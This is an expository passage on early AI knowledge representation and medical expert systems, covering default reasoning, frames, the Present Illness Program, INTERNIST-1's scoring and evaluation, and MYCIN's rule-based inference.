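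The drawback is that definitions cannot express what is merely typical. A KL-ONE network could record that every streptococcus is a gram-positive coccus, but not, as part of the same concept, that streptococci grow in chains, because the pneumococcus, a streptococcus that usually grows in pairs, would inherit that property. Most of what a doctor wants to know about streptococci is typical rather than true by definition. A builder had to leave such facts out or keep them in another part of the program, where KL-ONE's careful account of "is a" no longer applied.

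### Birds fly, penguins don't

Ordinary logic has the same difficulty. Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning*, explain it with a standard example. If all birds fly, all penguins are birds and no penguin flies, then the knowledge base becomes inconsistent as soon as it contains a penguin. The builder can change the first statement to "all birds that are not penguins fly". But then, given only that Tweety is a bird, the program cannot conclude that Tweety flies until it has proved that Tweety is not a penguin. Ostriches, kiwis and birds with broken wings also need exceptions, and the builder must rewrite the statement for each one.

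Logic is monotonic, which means that new information can add conclusions but never remove any. As the previous section showed, this made rules whose conclusions are certain easy to add. But a program that reasons about typical birds has to be able to withdraw a conclusion.

In a simple hierarchy, a network can handle exceptions by searching upward and stopping at the first answer. To find out whether an ostrich flies, the program looks at "ostrich", finds "can't fly" and stops before reaching "bird". For a canary, it finds nothing about flying at "canary", so it takes the answer from "bird". This works as long as each concept has only one concept directly above it.

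With several links upward, the nearest answer may not be the right one. Suppose Opus is a penguin, and someone has also entered, correctly but needlessly, that he is a bird:

```
Opus     -- is a -->           penguin
Opus     -- is a -->           bird
penguin  -- is a -->           bird
bird     -- typically -->      flies
penguin  -- typically not -->  flies
```

The path through "bird" to "flies" and the path through "penguin" to "does not fly" now both have two links. For a program that selects the shortest path, a link that added no information has created a tie.

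David Touretzky solved this in *The Mathematics of Inheritance Systems* (1986) by ordering concepts by specificity instead of counting links. In his ordering, Opus is nearer to "penguin" than to "bird" because the network contains a path from Opus through "penguin" to "bird". The properties of penguins therefore take precedence over those of birds, however many shortcut links anyone adds.

Raymond Reiter had taken a different route in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1980). He kept ordinary logic for certain knowledge and added a new kind of rule, the default, which has three parts:

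```
A : B
-----
  C
```

A default rule lets a program conclude C if A is among its beliefs and B is consistent with all of them. For birds, A is "x is a bird", and both B and C are "x flies". The program no longer has to prove that Tweety is not a penguin before concluding that Tweety flies, only to check that flying doesn't contradict its other beliefs. This check can take a lot of computation, and in full predicate logic no procedure can always establish that a contradiction is absent.

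Reiter's defaults do not give specific rules priority over general ones. Suppose the builder adds a second default, that penguins don't fly. Opus satisfies the first part of both defaults, and whichever the program applies first blocks the other. To get the right answer, the builder has to change B in the bird default to "x flies and is not a penguin". Touretzky's method gets the same result from the structure of the network, with no rewriting.

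### The Nixon diamond

Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both. Drawn as a network, the four links form a diamond, with Nixon at the bottom and "pacifist" at the top:

```
Nixon       -- is a -->           Quaker
Nixon       -- is a -->           Republican
Quaker      -- typically -->      pacifist
Republican  -- typically not -->  pacifist
```

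A program that stops at the first answer will call Nixon a pacifist or not depending on which link it happens to follow first.

Specificity doesn't help, since neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subclass of the other. Touretzky's method therefore allows two sets of conclusions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't.

Reiter's logic gives the same pair. The two certain facts are that Nixon is a Quaker and that he is a Republican. If we apply the Quaker default first, nothing contradicts his being a pacifist, so we add that belief. The Republican default then fails its consistency check, and there is nothing more to apply. Reiter calls the resulting set of beliefs an extension. Applying the Republican default first gives a second extension, with the opposite conclusion.

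Researchers disagreed about what a program should do next. A "credulous" program picks one extension and works within it, while a "sceptical" program accepts only what holds in every extension, and so reaches no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist. Scepticism seems more reasonable for deciding what to believe, but a doctor who has one default for treating a patient and another against it still has to act. Neither policy depends on which default is more reliable.

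The conclusion can also be wrong when no two defaults conflict. Most students are adults, and most adults are employed, but most students may not be employed. Reiter and Giovanni Criscuolo discussed an example of the same form, about high-school dropouts, in *On Interacting Defaults* (1981). Both methods chain the two links and conclude that a student is employed. A builder who notices the error can add a link from "student" to "not employed", which takes precedence in Touretzky's ordering, or add an exception for students to Reiter's default about adults.

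| Case | Touretzky's ordering | Reiter's simple defaults | Reiter's defaults with exceptions written in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Opus the penguin fly? | No | Yes or no, by extension | No |
| Is Nixon a pacifist? | Yes or no | Yes or no, by extension | Depends on the exception chosen |
| Is a student employed? | Yes, unless someone adds a contrary link | Yes | No conclusion |

The two wrong answers about students are the most worrying entries in the table, because the knowledge base contains nothing to show the builder that they are wrong.

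### Why "typically" is not a probability

"Birds typically fly" is a weaker claim than "all birds fly", since a single penguin refutes only the second. People don't consistently use "typically" to mean "with high probability", however. They accept that birds lay eggs, although males and chicks don't, but reject the statement that birds are female, although every bird that lays eggs is female. Typical facts often describe how a normal member of a kind lives or works, which depends only partly on frequency.

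Programs also treat default conclusions differently from probable ones. Once a program has concluded by default that Tweety flies, it treats that conclusion like an observed fact and can apply further defaults to it. It accepts the tenth conclusion in such a chain as firmly as the first, even though ten independent steps that each hold 95 per cent of the time all hold together only about 60 per cent of the time.

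Probabilistic reasoning can easily retract a conclusion when new information arrives. As Dubois and Prade point out, the probability that something flies can be high given that it is a bird and very low given that it is a bird and a penguin. Following Judea Pearl, who developed belief networks in the 1980s, they read an uncertain rule as "if all I know about x is A, then tentatively conclude" B. A production rule, by contrast, fires whenever A is among the known facts, whatever else is known.

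So a builder might hope to repair a semantic network by replacing "typically" with a number on each link. The students show why this isn't enough. Imagine a town with 10,000 adults, of whom 7,000 have jobs, and 1,000 students, of whom 900 are adults and the other 100 have no jobs. The link from "student" to "adult" gets a weight of 0.9 and the link from "adult" to "employed" gets 0.7. Here are three ways the town could be:

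| Kind of student | Adult students with jobs | Other adults with jobs | Share of all adults employed | Share of all students employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly full-time | 90 of 900 | 6,910 of 9,100 | 70% | 9% |
| Same as other adults | 630 of 900 | 6,370 of 9,100 | 70% | 63% |
| Mostly evening classes | 810 of 900 | 6,190 of 9,100 | 70% | 81% |

Both weights are the same in every row. Multiplying them gives 0.63, which is right only in the second row, where being a student makes no difference to an adult's chance of having a job. Multiplying the weights assumes this conditional independence, which is usually false for students. The program needs the share of *adult students* who are employed, and neither link stores it.

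A second weight on each link, for the reverse direction, would help a little. Dubois and Prade give the pair "most students are young" and "few young people are students", which can both be true. In the imaginary town, 9 per cent of adults are students and 30 per cent of adults have no job, so every adult student could be jobless. If there were 5,000 adult students and still only 3,000 jobless adults, at least 2,000 of the students would have to be employed, but this sets only a lower limit of 40 per cent on the share of adult students with jobs.

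Weights don't resolve the Nixon example either. If 90 per cent of Quakers and 20 per cent of Republicans are pacifists, the share of pacifists among people who are both could still be almost anything, particularly if there are few such people. The builder could assume that being a Quaker and being a Republican are conditionally independent, both among pacifists and among everyone else. The odds form of Bayes' theorem then gives an answer, but it also requires the share of pacifists in the whole population. If that share is 30 per cent, the probability that a Quaker Republican is a pacifist is 84 per cent. If it is 60 per cent, the probability falls to 60 per cent, because being a Quaker is then weaker evidence for pacifism and being a Republican is stronger evidence against it.

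## Frames and disease profiles: the Present Illness Program and INTERNIST-1

A semantic network spreads information about streptococci over many links, whereas a frame gathers it into one record and adds instructions for using it. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) argued that most theories of thinking worked with pieces of knowledge that were too small. In his view, someone who enters a room or hears a story recalls a whole structure for situations of that type and then changes the details that don't fit. Textbook descriptions of diseases are much like frames, and two medical programs of the 1970s, the Present Illness Program and INTERNIST-1, held one record for each disease. Few patients match a textbook exactly, so both programs also had to measure how well a patient fitted each record.

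### Slots, defaults and replacement frames

Minsky's best-known example is a child's birthday party. He took the story from Eugene Charniak's doctoral thesis. Jane has been invited to Jack's party. She wonders if he would like a kite, goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. Most children understand at once that Jane can't afford the present, although the words "present" and "money" do not appear. Here is a frame for the party, adapted from Minsky's and partly filled in:

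```
BIRTHDAY PARTY
  host:      Jack                        (from the story)
  guest:     Jane                        (from the story)
  dress:     Sunday best                 (default)
  games:     hide and seek               (default)
  meal:      cake, ice cream, hot dogs   (default)
  present:   kite?                       (no default)
               condition: must please the host
               to fill:   choose something,
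                          check that the host will like it,
                          find the money
```

The slot for the present has no default value, so the program has to look for one. Minsky suggested that a frame's slots could be the questions that a situation usually raises. The question "Will the host like it?" matches Jane's wondering about the kite, so the kite fills the slot. The question about money matches the piggy bank, whose own frame includes shaking as a way to get money out.

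The lines under "present" show how a frame can include instructions as well as facts. Minsky proposed that each slot could point to advice on how to find a value and report a difficulty. Later frame languages turned this advice into attached procedures, small programs that run when a slot needs a value or has just received one.

A frame can also link to frames that might replace it. Minsky borrowed this idea from Patrick Winston's thesis on how machines might learn descriptions. If a vision program expects a chair and finds four legs and a level surface but no back, the mismatch is "too few backs". A link with that label leads from the chair frame to the frames for tables and benches, and the program can try one of those without looking for the legs again. Sometimes the program can keep the original frame because there is an excuse for the mismatch. A chair that is much too small may be a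 toy, and a missing leg may be hidden behind another piece of furniture.

Minsky admitted that he often described structures without specifying the processes that would use them. He also said little about how a program should choose between two frames that both fit fairly well. He saw no basic problem in adding probabilities, but he distrusted them as a tool for reasoning, because "A Number cannot reflect the considerations that formed it". In chess, a low score for a position doesn't show what is wrong with it, so a program can't use the score to avoid the same kind of mistake elsewhere. Similarly, a score of 0.6 for a diagnosis doesn't show whether most of the tests are still to be done, or whether they are all done and one of them points firmly to something else.

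Minsky did not expect frames to prevent the mistake about students and jobs in the previous section, which came from chaining two "most" statements. A program that fills one frame's slots with other frames will tend to make the same mistake, and he expected people to make it too.

### Hayes: frames as logic

Minsky's paper included an attack on logic as a model of everyday thinking. A person crossing a road, for example, cannot first prove that no car is coming. Patrick Hayes replied in *The Logic of Frames* (1979) that most of a frame is ordinary logic in a different layout. A slot is a relation between two things, a filled slot is a statement that the relation holds, and the frame itself is a general statement:

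```
host(party-1, Jack)

for every x, if x is a birthday party, then
    some person is the host of x, and
    some thing is a present at x, and
    some food is the meal at x
```

In this translation, matching becomes a kind of inference, and Hayes showed that it depends on what the frame means. The statement above lets a program infer a birthday party's features once it knows that the event is a birthday party. To recognise a party from its features, the program needs the reverse statement, that anything with a host, a present and a meal is a birthday party. This holds only if the frame is a definition, and the definition would be too broad here because most weddings also have all three features.

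Defaults were harder to translate into logic. Hayes thought logic could include them if its statements could refer to what the program does and doesn't know, and Reiter's default rules soon provided one way to do this. Hayes also accepted that frames could be a useful way to organise a large memory.

Defenders of frames cared most about that last point. Grouping facts into a frame determines which ones a program retrieves together, and the empty slots suggest what to ask about next. A list of logical statements with the same content does neither. Hayes was right that the notation adds little to what a program can express, but the order of questions matters a great deal when a program has to interview a patient.

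His translation also shows what frames lacked for diagnosis. Neither "for every x" nor a slot marked "default" can express "in about half of cases". A disease frame is rarely a definition, since patients often lack some of its findings and have others it does not include.

### Triggers and scores in the Present Illness Program

The Present Illness Program, or PIP, took the history of a patient with oedema, swelling caused by fluid in the tissues. Pauker, Gorry, Kassirer and Schwartz described it in *Towards the Simulation of Clinical Cognition* (1976). Gorry had earlier written the Bayesian program that chose each test by looking one step ahead. Szolovits and Pauker write in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* that by the early 1970s he had turned against the older flowchart and probabilistic methods.

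PIP had frames for diseases and for states of the body that several diseases can cause. One of these is nephrotic syndrome, in which damaged kidneys leak protein into the urine. In abridged form, its frame looks like this:

```
NEPHROTIC SYNDROME
  triggers:          massive symmetrical oedema
                     low albumin (a protein) in the blood
                     more than 5 g of protein a day in the urine
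  other findings:    high blood cholesterol
                     fats in the urine
  is sufficient:     massive oedema, with more than
                     5 g of protein a day in the urine
  must not have:     urine free of protein
  may be caused by:  diabetes, lupus, some drugs
  consider instead:  cirrhosis, if there is fluid in the abdomen
```

The last line is a link of Minsky's kind, from a frame that fits badly to one that may fit better.

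Many findings fit dozens of diseases, so a program that activated every frame containing each finding would soon have too many hypotheses. In PIP, only a trigger could make a dormant frame active. The frames linked to it, such as those for possible causes and complications, then became semi-active, so weaker findings could activate them. High cholesterol alone would not activate the frame for nephrotic syndrome, but it could once the frame for a related kidney disease was active.

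PIP evaluated an active frame in two ways. It first checked the logical criteria. Massive oedema with more than 5 grams of protein a day established the syndrome, and urine free of protein ruled it out, with no arithmetic in either case. If the criteria did not settle the matter, the program computed a score from two ratios:

matching score = points for the patient's findings / most points the frame can earn

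binding score = findings the frame explains / all findings reported

The overall score was the average of the two. Findings that spoke against the hypothesis earned negative points.

For example, a frame might have a maximum score of five points. The patient has four findings, and the frame explains two of them, each worth one point. The matching score is 2/5, the binding score is 2/4, and the average is 0.45. If the patient also mentions an old scar and a sore elbow, the binding score falls to 2/6 and the average to about 0.37, although both findings are unrelated to the kidneys. Every finding counts equally in the binding score, so explaining the sore elbow raises a disease's binding score as much as explaining the oedema.

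The matching score also depends on the length of the frame. The same two findings would give a score of 1.0 in a frame that could earn only two points. The longer frame gets 0.4 because nobody has yet asked about its other findings. Under Bayes' theorem, an unasked question does not change the probability. Neither ratio includes the prior probability of the disease, so a rare disease and a common one with equally good matches get equal scores.

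These defects also affected the conversation with the patient, because PIP used the scores to decide which hypothesis to ask about. When two scores were close, a single answer could give a different disease the highest score and switch the questions to that disease.

### Categorical and probabilistic reasoning

Peter Szolovits and Stephen Pauker examined PIP, INTERNIST, MYCIN and other medical programs in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medical Diagnosis* (1978). They called a judgement categorical if a doctor makes it without serious reservations. Such judgements usually depend on few facts and are easy for others to check. A flowchart consists entirely of categorical steps. At the other extreme, decision analysis assigns a probability and a value to every possible outcome, then recommends the action with the best average result.

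A flowchart has no good way to handle a patient who almost meets a criterion, and its author has to anticipate every combination of findings. Decision analysis handles borderline patients well but needs numbers that may not be available. Szolovits and Pauker recommended categorical reasoning wherever it is adequate and probabilities for the remaining choices. PIP's frames built in this division, since a score mattered only where the logical criteria had not settled the question.

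The division works well only if both parts do. A criterion such as "must not have" can reject the right disease because of one mistaken laboratory report, and no other evidence can reverse this. PIP's scores could take other evidence into account, but their meaning was unclear. Szolovits later described the models of uncertainty in the early medical programs as "pseudo-probabilistic". Because a PIP score was a ratio of points and not a probability, the builders could not check a score of 0.45 by counting how many patients with that score had the disease, or combine it with the dangers of a treatment to decide whether to treat.

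### INTERNIST-1's three numbers

*A Comparative Study of Computer-Aided Clinical Diagnosis of Birth Defects* (Sherman, 1981) describes PIP and INTERNIST as the two programs proposed for general medical diagnosis. INTERNIST-1 came much closer to that goal. The computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers developed it at the University of Pittsburgh, aiming to cover all of internal medicine.

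*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base that took 15 person-years to build. It held more than 500 disease profiles, which drew on about 3,550 possible findings. It also held about 2,600 links between diseases and 6,500 entries on how one finding bears on another. For example, a patient with infrequent periods must be female.

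The team had first hoped to group diseases with a hierarchy like those in semantic networks. But infectious mononucleosis infects both the liver and the lymph nodes, and it could have only one place in their hierarchy. They kept the hierarchy but found another way to decide which diseases to compare.

Each profile lists the findings that doctors have reported with the disease. Every finding in it has two numbers, and a third number belongs to the finding itself, whatever the disease:

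- **Evoking strength** (0 to 5) answers the question of how strongly a doctor who sees the finding should consider this disease as its explanation. At 0 the finding is too common to be useful. At 3 the disease is its most common cause, and at 5 the finding occurs in no other disease.
- **Frequency** (1 to 5) is how often patients with the disease have the finding. At 1 they rarely have it, at 3 about half do, and at 5 essentially all do.
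- **Import** (1 to 5) is how much the finding needs an explanation. A doctor can usually ignore a finding with import 1, but one of the final diagnoses must explain a finding with import 5.

In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by alcohol, fever has a frequency of 4 because most patients with the disease have one, but an evoking strength of 0 because a fever is no reason to suspect the disease. A single weight could not express both facts. The numbers are the team's judgements after reading the literature, which seldom contained real statistics.

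To score a disease, the program converts the three numbers into points:

| Value | Evoking strength, if the disease explains a finding that is present | Frequency, if an expected finding is absent | Import, if the disease fails to explain a finding that is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

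The score is the sum of all these points, plus a bonus if the disease is linked to one the program has already diagnosed. The bonus is 20 times the frequency number on the link. Unlike PIP, INTERNIST-1 does not divide the score by the length of the profile, and findings nobody has asked about do not affect the score.

### Which diseases compete?

A patient may have several diseases, so INTERNIST-1 can't simply rule out every disease that scores below the top one. It treats two diseases as competitors if one explains every finding that the other explains, because the two together then explain no more than that one does alone. If each explains a finding that the other does not, the patient may have both.

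The program compares the top disease only with its competitors. If there are none, it concludes the top disease immediately. Otherwise it does so when the lead over the nearest competitor reaches 90 points, slightly more than the 80 points a disease gets for a finding that occurs in no other disease. With a smaller lead, it asks questions. If the second disease is 46 to 89 points behind, it asks about findings that would confirm the leader. If two to four diseases are within 45 points of the leader, it asks about whatever will separate them best. If there are five or more, it asks about findings that should be common in those diseases, to try to rule some out.

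In this small example, a patient has jaundice, bilirubin (a yellow pigment) in the urine, tenderness over the liver and a history of chronic alcoholism, but no fever. The figures for alcoholic hepatitis come from the published profile. The imports and the figures for the other disease, a gallstone in the bile duct, are invented.

| Finding | Alcoholic hepatitis | Stone in the bile duct |
|---|---|---|
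| Jaundice | +4 | +20 |
| Bilirubin in the urine | +10 | +10 |
| Tenderness | +10 | +10 |
| Chronic alcoholism | +10 | −6 (unexplained, import 2) |
| No fever | −15 | −7 |
| **Total** | **19** | **27** |

Hepatitis explains every finding and the stone explains all but the alcoholism, so the program treats them as competing diagnoses. The stone scores 8 points higher, and the program looks for a question whose answer will distinguish between them.

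Now a scan shows a stone. If this finding has an evoking strength of 4 and an import of 3, the stone's score rises to 67 points and the score for hepatitis falls to 9. Hepatitis does not explain the scan, and the stone does not explain the alcoholism, so the two diagnoses no longer compete. If nothing else competes with the stone, the program concludes that the patient has one, although its lead is only 58 points. It then sets aside every finding the stone explains. Only the alcoholism remains, and the program stops when no remaining finding has an import above 2. The patient may well have hepatitis too, but the program can no longer use the jaundice and tenderness as evidence for it.

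In simpler situations the procedure works much as a doctor might. In one published case, a woman over 55 had jaundice and an enlarged liver. The program narrowed the choice to chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis, then asked about her cholesterol, fatty deposits in her skin and misshapen red blood cells. The last two were absent, which favoured hepatitis, and the program concluded that she had it. Links from hepatitis then gave a bonus to fluid in the abdomen and to hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that liver failure can cause. The program requested one more test for encephalopathy, but nobody had performed it. The program then accepted weaker evidence and concluded that she had encephalopathy, as it was designed to do when useful questions ran out.

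### Why the points are not probabilities

Adding points can be a valid way to combine evidence. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a program can add the logarithms of likelihood ratios instead of multiplying the ratios. In the example from Warner's team in the first section, prior odds of 3.35 and ratios of 8, 2.67 and 0.83 become 0.53 + 0.90 + 0.43 − 0.08 = 1.78, and 10 to the power of 1.78 is again about 60. Evidence against the hypothesis has a negative weight. Szolovits suggests that INTERNIST's frequency number is best understood as a likelihood ratio on a logarithmic scale.

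This interpretation does not fit the evoking strength. By definition, the evoking strength depends on the share of a finding's cases that the disease causes, so it already reflects how common the disease is. Adding several evoking strengths therefore counts the disease's prior probability several times.

Suppose diseases A and B produce each of three findings equally often, nothing else produces them, and A is nine times as common as B. A is then the overwhelming cause of each finding, with an evoking strength of 4, and B is an unusual cause, with a strength of 1. If a patient has all three findings, the program gives A 120 points and B 12, and concludes A because of the 108-point lead. But each finding has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it favours neither disease. The odds remain 9 to 1, and one such patient in ten has B. The program makes this error even if the findings are conditionally independent.

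Findings are often related, but INTERNIST-1 awarded full points for each. For example, people with too much bilirubin of a certain type in their blood usually have it in their urine too, and the program counted both. Miller and colleagues found that this redundancy made the program favour the most common explanation for a group of findings too strongly. This is the same mistake as listing a symptom twice in Warner's table, but it is harder to avoid when hundreds of profiles share thousands of findings. The alcoholic hepatitis profile has about 70 findings, including jaundice, dark urine and bilirubin in the urine, which are largely effects of the same excess pigment. The program's 6,500 entries on related findings recorded when one finding implied or excluded another, but they did not reduce the points.

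### Nineteen hospital cases

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. The cases came from conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital in which an expert discusses a difficult case before a pathologist reveals the diagnosis. The program received only the findings that the expert had. The cases contained 43 major diagnoses, and the team compared the program's performance with that of the experts and the doctors who had treated the patients.

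| | INTERNIST-1 | Treating doctors | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diseases named that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 58 per cent of the diagnoses, the treating doctors 65 per cent and the discussants 81 per cent. In 7 instances the program was right where the treating doctors or the discussant had failed, and it named slightly fewer wrong diseases than either group of doctors. This is a strong performance for a program that added up rough judgements.

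The test favoured the program because the team reviewed 42 cases and excluded the 23 in which the knowledge base lacked a major diagnosis. The doctors had to consider all of medicine, whereas INTERNIST-1 covered an estimated 70 to 75 per cent of the major diseases in its field. On all 42 cases, it would have missed at least one major diagnosis in more than half. But these cases were unusually hard, so the results give little idea of how the program would have done with ordinary patients. Its builders concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use.

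The most frequent fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case, the program diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy and attributed the patient's low blood potassium to it. But low potassium contributes to encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. The profile listed a disease's causes and effects together without distinguishing them. Once the program had concluded a diagnosis, it could not withdraw it, whatever the later findings were.

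In another case it could not tell whether a swollen pancreas or a swollen liver was pressing on the stomach, and it diagnosed liver cancer in a patient with pancreatitis. Because it dealt with one group of competing diseases at a time, it also could not consider a patient's related problems together. Doctors have to decide which findings belong together before they can compare explanations. Pople (1982) set out to describe this part of their work in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, partly because Allen Newell had complained that researchers had never precisely defined the task of medical diagnosis.

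Miller and colleagues proposed adding intermediate states of the body between diseases and findings. A state called "abnormal bilirubin metabolism and transport", for instance, would explain bilirubin in both blood and urine. A disease that causes this state would then earn points for it once, instead of for each of its effects. The profile would also separate the factors that lead to a disease from the findings it causes. The team planned these changes for a successor, CADUCEUS. Other researchers later replaced the points with probabilities in QMR-DT, a version of the knowledge base that had grown out of INTERNIST-1.

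## MYCIN: backward-chained rules and a reusable inference engine

INTERNIST-1 covered most of internal medicine but only diagnosed diseases. MYCIN dealt only with serious infections, at first blood infections and later meningitis, but it also recommended drugs. A doctor treating such an infection has four decisions to make.

1. Is the infection significant? Bacteria live harmlessly on the skin and in the throat, and they can contaminate a sample on its way to the laboratory.
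2. Which organism is causing it?
3. Which drugs are likely to work against that organism?
4. Which of those drugs suits this patient, given allergies, age and the state of the kidneys?

Laboratory results that answer the second and third questions often come too late for the first dose, so the doctor has to rely on the patient's history and on early clues such as how the organism stains.

Doctors often made these decisions badly. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* cites a 1972 study of a community hospital, in which a panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 13 per cent of antibiotic treatments rational and 66 per cent clearly irrational. Half of the patients in the irrational group needed an antibiotic, but most of them had received the wrong one for their condition.

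### Objects, attributes, values and certainties

Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, explains that MYCIN stored every fact as a value for some attribute of some object, together with a number for how certain the value was:

```
OBJECT       ATTRIBUTE    VALUE (CERTAINTY)
ORGANISM-1   gram stain   negative (1.0)
ORGANISM-1   identity     streptococcus (0.7), staphylococcus (0.3)
ORGANISM-2   grows in     clumps (0.6), chains (0.3), pairs (-0.8)
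```

The number is a certainty factor, or CF. The program treated a value with a CF of 1 as established and one with a CF of −1 as ruled out. Doctors could attach a whole number from −10 to 10 to an answer, and the program divided it by 10. Shortliffe chose this scale partly to discourage comparisons with probabilities. An answer without a number counted as certain, and a doctor could also answer "unknown".

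The objects formed a tree, with the patient at the top, the cultures below, and the organisms grown from each culture below that. To apply a rule about organisms from throat cultures, MYCIN could use the tree to look up where each organism's culture was taken, even if the patient had several cultures.

Each rule also had a CF. The rule about gram-positive cocci in chains in the first section is from MYCIN, where it has a CF of 0.7 instead of the word "probably". MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

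### Working backward from the treatment

A consultation was an attempt to apply a single rule, the goal rule. In shortened form:

```
IF    there is an organism that requires treatment, and
      the program has considered other organisms that
      may be present but have not grown in a culture
THEN  list the drugs that may work and choose the best
```

The inference engine chained backward from the first condition, through rules about which organisms mattered, to facts that only the doctor could supply. For each condition on the way, it did the following:

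1. It identified the attribute in the condition and checked whether it had already worked out a value.
2. If not, and the attribute was something a laboratory reports, it asked the doctor. If the doctor did not know, it tried the rules that draw conclusions about that attribute.
3. If the attribute was a matter of judgement, such as whether an organism was a contaminant, it tried the rules first and asked the doctor only if they gave no answer.
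4. It then tested the condition. A CF of 0.2 or less counted as failure, and the engine dropped the rule without looking at the remaining conditions.

When all the conditions of a rule held, the engine recorded the conclusion and went on to the next rule about the same attribute. It tried every relevant rule before using the result, because most of MYCIN's rules gave only partial support, and a later rule might support a different organism or count against the first. A program whose rules are certain can stop at the first rule that gives an answer. The engine also searched more widely than a rule's condition required. To check whether the infection was meningitis, for example, it ran all the rules about the type of infection, including those for other types.

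According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), MYCIN would have reached the same conclusions by working forward from the data. Backward chaining made the program easier to explain to the experts who wrote the rules, and it limited the program's questions to those whose answers a rule needed.

### Naming an organism from a blood culture

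Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print part of a consultation about an organism from a patient's blood. The engine wants its identity and first asks the doctor, who cannot supply a definite answer. It then turns to the rules. One of them identifies gram-negative cocci as probably *Neisseria*, but this organism is a rod, so the rule fails. Later the engine reaches Rule 003, which depends on Rule 037:

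```
Rule 003
IF    the culture came from a normally sterile source, and
      the organism resembles one or more members of its
      category in its growth pattern and need for oxygen
THEN  each of those members may be its identity (0.9)

Rule 037
IF    the organism is gram-negative, and
      its shape is a rod, and
      it can grow with or without oxygen, and
      the patient did not catch it in hospital
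THEN  its category is Enterobacteriaceae (0.8)
```

Blood is normally sterile, so the first condition of Rule 003 holds. The second requires the organism's category, so the engine tries Rule 037. It already has the organism's stain and shape, and another rule has concluded with a CF of 0.8 that the organism can grow with or without oxygen. Only the last condition is unresolved, so the program asks the user whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

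The patient did not, so Rule 037 succeeds. Its conclusion gets a CF somewhat below 0.8 because the oxygen condition is uncertain. The engine returns to Rule 003, compares the organism with the members of the Enterobacteriaceae (a family that includes *E. coli*), and adds support for each match. It then continues with any remaining rules about the organism's identity.

The program kept every organism with enough support and looked for a small number of drugs that would cover them all. A separate table gave the share of each organism's samples at Stanford Hospital that each drug had stopped in the laboratory. For *Pseudomonas*, gentamicin scored 0.96 and carbenicillin 0.65. These numbers were measured frequencies, unlike the CFs on the diagnostic rules, which were experts' judgements. Choosing the best combination involved so many comparisons that the team wrote most of this step as ordinary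 procedures instead of rules.

### "Why", "how" and new rules

A doctor who wondered why the program had asked the hospital question could type WHY. The program then printed Rule 037, listing the conditions it had already established separately from the one it was asking about. A second WHY printed Rule 003, which showed why the program needed the category. The HOW command showed where a fact had come from. When the doctor asked how the program knew about the oxygen, it cited the rule it had used. For the gram stain, it printed "You said so" with the number of the question.

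MYCIN could explain its reasoning because it kept a record of its goals, rules and questions, and could read its rules as data. All the rules were built from a library of about 60 standard parts, each with an English template. Scott and colleagues point out that nobody has to write a separate explanation for a new rule made from these parts.

Randall Davis used the same property to help experts correct the knowledge base. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* describes his program, TEIRESIAS. An expert who saw MYCIN name the wrong organism could ask how it had reached that conclusion and follow the rules back to a mistake or a gap. The expert then stated a new rule in a restricted form of English, and TEIRESIAS used patterns it had found in the existing rules to help interpret it. The engine filed the new rule under the attribute in its conclusion, so the next consultation could use it.

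The team still needed programmers who understood the knowledge base. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls the attempts to do without them "largely unsuccessful". The team also appointed one person, a "czar", to keep the rules consistent, which would hardly have been necessary if the rules had been fully modular.

The third benefit was reuse. William van Melle removed the medical knowledge from MYCIN and turned the rest into EMYCIN, a general tool for building consultation programs. Builders used it for blood clotting disorders, complications of pregnancy, tax advice and structural engineering. PUFF, which interpreted lung function tests, needed only one kind of object instead of MYCIN's tree, and later took its data directly from the measuring instruments. SACON, the structural engineering program, did well using only rules that were certain. Wyatt notes in a commentary on MYCIN that the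 release of EMYCIN encouraged many universities and companies to experiment with expert systems in the early 1980s.

EMYCIN suited problems in which a program weighs a fixed set of data and chooses from a list of possible answers. It assumed that no new data would arrive, so it was a poor fit for monitoring a patient over time. It was also a poor fit for planning. MYCIN's choice of drugs was a planning problem, so the engine could not have handled all of MYCIN's task without extra procedures.

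### What the rules left out

William Clancey, another member of the team, built a program called GUIDON to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He assumed that knowledge good enough for treating patients would be good enough for teaching. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, explains why it was not. One of his examples is Rule 535:

```
IF    the infection is meningitis, and
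      only circumstantial evidence is available, and
      the meningitis is bacterial, and
      the patient is older than 17, and
      the patient is an alcoholic
THEN  the organism may be
      the pneumococcus (0.3) or E. coli (0.2)
```

Although all five conditions have the same form, only the last is evidence for these two organisms. The age condition stops the program from asking whether a child drinks. The first three determine when the rule applies. MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis before considering whether it was bacterial because the rule writers had put the conditions in that order. Reversing them would change the order of the questions but not the logic of the rule.

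Across the knowledge base, such conditions formed a diagnostic plan that went from infection to meningitis, then to bacterial meningitis, and finally to particular bacteria. A good teacher would explain this plan to students. MYCIN followed it, but the program contained no explicit statement of the plan, and its rules did not even include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

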